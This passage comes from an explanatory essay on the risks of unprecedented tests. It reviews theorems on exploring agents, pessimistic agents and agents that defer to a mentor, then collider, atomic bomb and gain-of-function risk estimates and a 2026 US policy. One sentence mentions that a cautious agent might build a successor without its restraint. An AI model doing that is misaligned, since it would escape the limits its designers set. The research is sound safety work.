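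4. In the second environment, the agent could secure a value of 1 by pulling the lever. Its actual prospects stay below 1 by a gap that never closes, because of the No Heaven assumption. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there.
5. But the agent has to be asymptotically optimal in the second environment too, so it must pull the lever an eleventh time. The same reasoning applies to the twelfth pull and every later one.

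The argument also works for any fixed-length sequence of actions that a computer could specify, provided that the situation in which the agent could start it keeps recurring. If one such sequence has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the risk accumulates as it does in Taleb and colleagues' repeated tests. Because the agent never stops trying the sequence, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless the opportunity disappears.

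The full theorem covers any event, not only destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point there is no recognisable, recurring opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability. The result is slightly milder for weakly optimal agents, because opportunities may continue in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

Cohen and colleagues use "incapacitation" for the case where an agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible to it. This wouldn't damage a chess program, but a person or an autopilot with no means of self-destruction would have lost most of their ordinary abilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that mental hospitals know even a pen gives a patient that capacity. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, since the theorem holds whether it means that all future rewards are zero or that the agent's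 actions no longer affect anything.

Someone testing a system often wants to make a disaster unreachable. Testing a relay on a bench does this, but the tester, like the incapacitated agent, also loses the chance to learn what can only be learned on the live grid.

The theorem is not a reason to avoid any particular test. It gives no timetable, so an agent could meet the standard and still survive for a billion years. The standard is also excessively demanding, since the agent must take seriously the possibility that the eleventh pull of a lever brings paradise for no reason. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Human testers can leave such questions open, but if some trials may be fatal, they can't promise both to settle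 every question by trial and to survive.

### When the agent gives up

A Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises expected reward, may decide that another trial isn't worth it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that its reward will never rise to 1. The agent values a reward in each round at 90% of the same reward one round earlier.

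At the start, there is a one in four chance that the second action already gives a reward. Trying it once, and staying with it if it does, is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has dropped to about 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. So the agent goes back to the safe action for good, even if the second action would have started giving rewards in round 101.

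This is the same calculation as the value of information in the last section. Marcus Hutter conjectured that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, was weakly asymptotically optimal. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues think stopping looks reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

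However, an agent that is willing to stop may not stop in time. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI may avoid traps or walk into them, depending on the probabilities it starts with. For example, an agent that starts out thinking the lever probably leads to paradise will pull it.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

One approach is to leave exploration to a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted program. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

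*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is more cautious when it acts alone. The agent keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its environment works, and assigns each a probability. It selects the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst expected reward under any of them is highest. This is maximin restricted to plausible world-models. The agent defers to the mentor if even the best policy's worst-case expected reward is zero, and sometimes when the mentor might do much better.

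Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. For any such event, consider a world-model that matches the true environment until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. Observations made before the event fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model under consideration, so any policy that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then does something else or calls the mentor.

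An asymptotically optimal agent has to test a possibility in case it is Heaven, while a pessimistic agent leaves the same possibility untested in case it is Hell.

The designers of the pessimistic agent do not have to describe the catastrophe they fear. The proof works because the agent's list of world-models includes one for every event that a program could detect within certain limits of time and memory. A human tester has no such list, so the proof does not solve the problem of the residual state for them. They can still defer when something is new, as the agent does, but without the agent's guarantee.

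The guarantee also demands extreme pessimism. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause a given event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent first gives the true world-model, and c is how probable the doomed version is compared with the true one. If, for illustration, w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the bound at 95% pessimism is 5,000, which guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The agent can start with a higher w if a mentor controls it for a long time first, but the computation is intractable except for very simple sets of world-models.

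Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar result with a simpler design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could fall as low as −L, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If p is the probability that rewards will be −L from now on, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, this happens if p is at least 0.2%. The agent also hands control to the mentor at random so that it can learn. The probability of a random handover is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000.

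If L is large enough, this agent never triggers an event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so a catastrophe that takes 20 more bits to describe needs an L about a million times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent isn't computable and that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

Both designs treat good and bad novelties alike. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin and one yields twice the reward, Cohen and Hutter's agent learns to prefer that one. But the first deliberate failure test of its kind is an unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to the mentor. The mentor would then have to decide whether to run the test, which is the decision the agent was supposed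 to help with.

### How often a learner has to ask

An agent that asks a mentor for help in every round is safe but has learned nothing useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* whether the agent can ask less often over time. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

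They also assume "local generalisation": an action that the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most L × d, where d is the distance between the two situations and L is now a fixed limit on the safety lost per unit of distance.

Even so, they prove that any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. In the proof, situations are points on a line divided into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, which the agent cannot infer from the correct actions in other sections.

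Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the sections. There it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds only a 0.0025% chance of catastrophe on average, because the sections are short. Together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

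The agent can escape if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. An example is the class of rules that shut a machine down whenever a single reading passes some limit. A few well-placed questions locate the limit closely, whereas no number of answers helps with sections that have nothing to do with each other. (The exact conditions use standard measures of how complicated a class of rules is.)

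Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for such cases. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then acts on that prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar situation before. Otherwise, it asks. The agent makes few mistakes because the mentor's policy is learnable, and each mistake adds little risk because it happens only in situations similar to those where the mentor recommended that action. As the number of rounds grows, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

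In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents whose actions permanently change what they face next and that must earn reward as well as survive. The agent still performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. But requests decline very slowly when it takes many numbers to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, their bound is as follows.

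| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share of rounds with a question, over a million rounds | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A power grid has far more than ten relevant numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect way to recognize unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. I take the theorem as proof that safe learning is possible in principle, not as an estimate of how much supervision a real system needs.

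### When there is nobody to ask

People who run a new kind of test rarely have a mentor who can predict the result, but the theorems don't require one. As Ebtekar and Cohen note, a mentor only has to know one safe action and need not recognise every dangerous one. An experienced engineer who has no idea what cutting the line would do can still advise leaving it connected.

But the agent is then guaranteed only to do about as well as the engineer. If the grid has a hidden weakness that the engineer would never look for, the same winter fault may still bring it down when an agent follows this advice. Plaut and colleagues measure their agent against the mentor for this reason, and suggest that where no safe mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

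*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or act, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit. The agent is given one familiar situation in which acting is beneficial, and a limit L on how much the reward for acting can change per unit of distance from that situation.

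The agent learns nothing by abstaining, so it has to act sometimes. If every situation is far from the familiar one, it has no safe way to begin. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, all at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar situation, and L is 1. Acting might gain 1 every round or lose 999 every round. An agent that never acts could miss out on 1,000 in total, and one that acts even once could lose 999. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected regret is about 500 whether or not the agent tries acting, as in Heaven or Hell.

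When some situations are closer, the agent can learn from mistakes that are bad but not catastrophic. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation, at a distance of about 7 for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million. The agent always abstains outside the boundary. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. If L is 1, no action inside the boundary can lose much more than the boundary's distance. If the situations all come from one fixed distribution, the average regret per round goes to zero.

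Of these results, this one is the closest to a contained failure test, and it supports starting near conditions that the testers already understand. But it applies only if doing nothing is safe. If the weakness could start a cascade by itself, the grid operator has no safe option and must again compare q with s.

The testers also need to know L, and many systems have no useful value for it. In the 2006 disturbance, the relay at RWE's end of the line tripped at 2,100 amperes. Tests at 2,000 and 2,050 amperes would have passed without revealing what a slightly higher current would do. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays, where the risk of cancer might jump once a spot is larger than 3 millimetres. They answer that a better description would treat spots on either side of the limit as dissimilar. E.ON Netz's dispatchers could have described the line that way only if they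 had known the relay's setting.

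## Risk calculations made before unprecedented experiments

Testers who have no mentor and cannot start small may still be able to calculate the danger beforehand. Scientists did this for the first atomic bomb, large particle colliders, and laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous. In each case, some people feared millions of deaths or worse, and there had been no earlier disaster of the same kind from which to estimate the risk.

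### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the air nearby and might make more nitrogen fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

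Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon concluded that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later wrote out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Fusion can spread through air only if the hot air gains energy from it faster than it radiates energy away, so they compared the two rates. They calculated the gain by assuming that nitrogen was far more reactive than anyone expected, and the loss from the radiation that fast electrons give off as they pass nuclei. The loss was greater at every temperature. Electrons would lose still more energy by colliding with light at temperatures that only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce.

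Nobody had measured how fast nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also conceded that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They thought it unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test, but the physicists had done the main calculations before the test.

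It contains no probability. The figure that people often quote comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, and published an article in 1959. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Compton's own memoir, from 1956, has him saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but gives no such threshold. In 1976 Bethe rejected Buck's version and wrote that ignition had never been a matter of probability, because it was simply impossible. (The story still circulates, partly among people who want AI developers to make a similar calculation.)

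If Compton did set that threshold, it was not very strict. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. But the Americans believed that Germany was also building a bomb. If the atmosphere could burn, a German explosion would have ignited it too, so stopping the American project would not have removed the danger.

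### Collisions that have already happened in nature

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study the debris. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, critics worried that it might destroy the Earth by producing "strange matter", a hypothetical substance containing a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. If a small lump of it, called a strangelet, were stable and negatively charged, it might attract nuclei and convert them, growing until it consumed the planet. Another fear was that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state, and that a violent collision could tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and probably make the universe uninhabitable.

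Theory alone could not settle whether strangelets were dangerous, because models disagreed widely about their stability and charge. But the Moon has survived billions of years of strikes by cosmic rays (fast particles from space), many of which have more energy than a collider can produce.

This argument also gives an upper bound on the risk. Suppose the Moon has already undergone as many relevant collisions as N colliders would produce in their working lives. If each collider had a probability p of causing a disaster, the Moon would have survived with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. That probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. If N were 300,000, a number chosen only for illustration, the Moon's survival would rule out only values of p above about 1 in 100,000.

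Wit Busza and three other physicists reviewed RHIC's safety for Brookhaven in 1999, and their most cautious bound was about that size. At first they treated the cosmic-ray bounds as reassuring on their own. In the revised version they declined to say how small a risk would be acceptable, and based their argument on theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets could not form.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that the bounds looked much less comforting when converted into expected deaths. Kent multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a later bound.

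| Bound | Greatest chance of catastrophe over the collider's life | Greatest expected number of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza and co-authors, most cautious version | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Arnon Dar and co-authors | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, assuming ten years of operation | 1 in 100 billion | 0.06 |

Kent calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10 billion per year, even giving no weight to future generations. Only the last of the three bounds meets this standard. Kent also wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it.

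Busza and his co-authors did not expect 60,000 deaths, because the bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent argues that a safety case based on the bound alone does not exclude a risk of that size. Anyone who claims the risk is smaller has to rely on the theory, so the claim depends on how reliable the theory is.

The cosmic-ray argument had to be revised. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would produce fast strangelets, which are less likely to interact with matter than the slow ones from a head-on collision in a collider. Dar and his co-authors therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the resulting strangelets, and new stars would absorb them, so dangerous strangelets would cause an excess of exploding stars.

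Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005 that anyone asking how common such disasters are must live on a planet that has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if disasters were common and they had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom addressed this by using the Earth's age. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before many disasters had struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that disasters are rare. They were the first to publish this correction, five years after RHIC began running.

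### Black holes and the changing case for safety

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which started up in 2008, raised a different fear, that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017) describes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* how physicists' reasons for dismissing this danger changed.

| Year | Reason for thinking the Earth was safe | What happened next |
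|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider could make a black hole in the foreseeable future | In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions |
| 2003 | A black hole would quickly evaporate by Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it |
| 2008 | A black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or else certain stars could not have survived | Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, disputed this, and the authors answered some of his points |

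In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons for thinking the LHC safe, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate. Second, any that did not evaporate should keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made charged black holes too, and the Earth would have stopped some of them long ago without harm. Third, if black holes were both stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. In every scenario where a black hole could consume the Earth quickly, black holes would also have destroyed such stars, but astronomers still observe old ones.

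Ord and colleagues regard giving three reasons as a good way to build a safety case. If each reason had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong once in a million cases. But the reasons are not fully independent, because they rely on some of the same physics and the same two people assembled them.

The LHC has now operated for years and has damaged only its own parts. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems because, as Tegmark and Bostrom argued, nobody would be here to observe the failure if the disaster critics feared had happened.

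### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned these worries into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Experts who calculate the risk have to assume that their own argument is sound, so they produce P(X | A), the probability of X given A. The person deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X). The catastrophe can happen either with the argument sound or with it unsound (¬A), and adding the two cases gives

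P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A)

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and even if it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then about one in a billion, while the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

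The formula also applies when experts call something impossible. Bethe's claim that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere sets P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero. It does not change the second term, which is the probability that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens.

A safety argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which is a failure of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left an important reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough, and calculation errors are independent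 of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With invented values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the whole argument has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong.

Nobody has reliable error rates for risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collect some from other work.

| Work | Errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.1% to 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best |
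| Drug administration in hospitals | About 1% to 2% of doses are wrong |
| Papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% of statistical results are flawed |
| Spreadsheets in everyday use | Audits find error rates of around 88% |

Dar and his co-authors argued in about 30 steps that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

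Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive could be no higher than about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, which they consider generous, the chance of disaster given a wrong argument would have to be below 0.15%. They see no good reason to be that confident, and conclude that CERN's report should not be treated as the final assessment of the risk.

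### What this does to the grid operator's decision

In the grid example, testing is better than not testing if q, the chance that the test starts a cascade, is below 0.0015. Suppose a simulation puts q at one in a million. The operator thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulation is badly wrong, in which case the cut would start a cascade with probability 0.2. Then

q = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

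This is about two thousand times the simulated figure, and it reverses the decision.

| Chance that the simulation is badly wrong | Overall q | Expected value of testing | Better choice (not testing is worth −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −5.01 | Test |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | −7 | Test |
| 0.75% | 0.0015 | −20 | Equal |
| 1% | 0.002 | −25 | Do not test |
| 5% | 0.01 | −105 | Do not test |

The simulated value of q has almost no effect on the result. Even if the engineers refined their simulation and lowered q to one in a billion, the operator should still refuse the test, but a better reason to trust the simulation would strengthen the case for running it.

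If a second simulation also had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the two failed independently, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases and q would drop to about 0.00002. But simulations of the same grid often use the same data. If the second were wrong half the time that the first was, q would be about 0.001, only slightly below the threshold.

The table is based on the assumption that an untested grid is safe from large cascades. This is also a prediction of the simulation, and it may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose that if the simulation is wrong, an ordinary fault would later start a cascade with probability 0.1 unless the operator tests and repairs the line. Not testing then has an extra 0.001 chance of losing 10,000, so its expected value is −30, compared with −25 for testing. Doubt about a model is a reason against testing only to the extent that the model's errors make testing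 more dangerous than waiting.

### Objections to the formula

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk estimate as raise it. But when the stated risk is one in a billion, the estimate has almost no room to fall, so nearly any doubt raises it. The same reasoning would lower an estimate of nearly 100%.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that the risks of dropping it and not dropping it cancel, as in Greaves's simple cluelessness, because nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world. That answer does not cover black holes, because physicists had described a mechanism for them that depended on running the collider.

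The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and people should take stated risks at face value. In their example, the estimated risk would still be about 0.9 × one in a billion + 0.1 × one in a million, or roughly one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure.

A more serious difficulty is the value of P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part to estimate and use invented numbers. Error rates from hospitals and journals don't help, because they measure how often work contains mistakes, not how often a mistake conceals a real danger. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that RHIC was safe, yet their corrected upper bound on the risk was about two thousand times lower than the one from Dar and his co-authors. Each time physicists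 abandoned a reason for thinking black holes harmless, they found another.

If a safety argument is unsound, people should return to roughly the probability they gave the disaster before anyone made the argument. Engineers have seen many blackouts, so a 0.2 chance that a badly understood grid fails is believable. Nobody has seen a strangelet, and people's initial estimates of the chance that one would destroy the Earth could reasonably differ by a factor of a million. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding how far to trust a very small estimate than for producing a better one.

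Ord and colleagues think some tiny probabilities are reliable, such as those calculated for lotteries. They suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, having other people repeat the calculation, and having one team look for dangers to challenge the assessment made by another.

### How a court could judge

A judge ruling on a dangerous experiment cannot redo the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the LHC for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. Johnson (2009) therefore wrote up the dispute as an imaginary court case in *The Black Hole Case*.

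Past rulings differ on whether courts should weigh probabilities. Johnson cites a 1946 American appeals court ruling on coal mining under a railway line, which held that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this is as strict as the lexical rule. In 1997 another court used calculated costs and probabilities when it refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

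Johnson doubts that calculated odds can settle a case like the LHC, partly because the people who understand the experiment want it to happen. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings already had approval for a visiting position at CERN. John Ellis, a senior theorist who worked on the safety case, later called such reviews a foregone conclusion, although he thought the public was entitled to them. CERN's chief scientist told a reporter that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small.

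The assessment may also need facts that only the experiment can supply. How fast a stable black hole would grow depends on how many dimensions space has, which the LHC might help to discover. Johnson reports that, in Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a black hole would take billions of years to consume the Earth for some numbers of dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years for one.

Johnson would have judges examine the scientists' careers, their organisation and its habits, and how far the case for safety depends on judgement, instead of examining the odds. A long chain of reasoning leaves more room for bias than a short one. Judges could also compare what experts say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. The earlier article adds tests for weak theory, faulty work, and credulity or neglect.

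CERN's own accidents show that even careful expert review can miss simple errors. In 2007 a magnet for the LHC broke apart during a test because its designers had overlooked a basic balance of forces. The director of Fermilab, which built the magnet, said that four engineering reviews had also missed the problem.

This approach helps a judge decide how much to trust the experts, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the experiment is. Johnson suggests that a safety assessment might have a 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and treats that chance as most of the upper limit on the total risk. The limit assumes that disaster is certain if the assessment is wrong. A judge who used it as an estimate would stop nearly every experiment that anyone had described as a threat to the world. The critics may also be biased or mistaken, so a court would have to examine them in the same way.

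### The risk of making a virus more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers wanted to know whether that could change in nature. Critics feared the new viruses would escape.

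In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used American records of laboratory infections to estimate the risk of experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible. They calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments, replied in 2015 that an accident in his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

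| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a laboratory infection | 0.2% per laboratory per year | Far lower, because the records involve other microbes, and his laboratory had extra containment and vaccinated staff |
| Chance that one infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | Lower, because of antiviral drugs and quarantine |
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than about 3 in 100 billion |
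| Deaths in a pandemic | About 20 million to more than a billion | Probably fewer, since ferrets that caught the virus through the air survived |

Fouchier's estimate of the annual chance of a pandemic is between 3 million and 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. This gap doesn't depend on how many people a pandemic would kill. Even with a toll of more than a billion, Fouchier's probability gives less than 0.1 expected deaths a year. The chance that an infection spreads widely explains little of the gap, since it varies only twelvefold within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. If that chance is 5%, Fouchier's figure implies one laboratory infection in about 1.6 billion years, while theirs implies one in 500 years. Almost all the disagreement is therefore about how well the laboratory's precautions work.

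Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate rests on four cases in about 2,000 laboratory-years. Because of sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 0.05% and 0.5% per laboratory-year. They also applied this average rate to a laboratory that was probably safer than average. These weaknesses might explain a tenfold or hundredfold difference, but not a millionfold one.

Fouchier got his number by multiplying the effects of many precautions, which is valid only if they fail independently. A careless worker or an unnoticed leak can defeat several at once. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught SARS in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing it spread to other people.

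The flawed-argument formula shows how little we can rely on Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years. Suppose his calculation had only a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and that the true risk would then be the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, 1 in 10,000 per year. The overall risk would be one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times what he calculated. That would mean 20 expected deaths per laboratory per year if a pandemic killed 20 million people, and 1,000 if it killed a billion.

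These figures leave out the experiments' benefits. The experiments might prevent more deaths than they risk if they help people recognise a dangerous strain or prepare a vaccine. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge. If so, the case for the risky experiments is weaker.

### From risk estimates to American rules

The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and replaced the pause with case-by-case review in 2017. An executive order suspended funding again in May 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026, replaces the earlier rules.

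The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by two conditions. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals. Work that only has the potential for such an outcome can receive funding after an independent body reviews it. The researchers and their institution must supply a full assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category.

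The policy sets no acceptable probability of a pandemic and no limit on expected deaths, so reviewers could still disagree as widely as Fouchier and Lipsitch did. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". This definition excludes anything technically possible but highly unlikely, so reviewers don't have to consider every far-fetched mutation. But it depends only on likelihood, and an unlikely change in a virus could still account for most of the expected deaths if the resulting pandemic would be bad enough.

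If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the scientist in charge must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal money for up to five years. This gives people a reason to watch for outcomes they did not expect. It may also discourage them from starting experiments whose results they cannot predict, including some that would be safe.

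The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that take federal money have to report it. The U.S. government says it will explore further measures. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The policy does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures, and reviewers can speed up decisions in an emergency.

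Under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until NIH issues its own requirements and the review body exists. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up that body and until 17 November to issue guidance. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) separately proposes new biosafety rules for all biohazards, to replace guidelines written soon after the Asilomar conference.

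In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage infectious disease research of all kinds. Other specialists warned in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. If they are right, the ban also creates a pandemic risk, which nobody has estimated any more reliably than the chance of a pathogen escaping.

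## Systems broken on purpose under controlled conditions

Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about how well a laboratory's precautions would work, and nobody could settle the matter by letting a virus escape. Engineers can sometimes settle such questions by building a copy of a dangerous system and deliberately breaking it where its failure will hurt nobody.

American reactor designers began breaking reactors on purpose under controlled conditions in the Idaho desert in the 1950s. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, Walter Zinn, who ran Argonne National Laboratory, told the Atomic Energy Commission that without such tests, nuclear hazards would remain speculation.

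### A reactor that melted more than planned

A reactor splits uranium atoms with neutrons, and each split releases more neutrons. In many designs, water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split atoms. If the power surges, the water boils, the steam pushes water out of the core, and the reaction weakens, which gives some protection against a runaway reaction. In 1953 Argonne built BORAX-I, a small open-topped reactor, partly to find out how large a surge this effect could stop.

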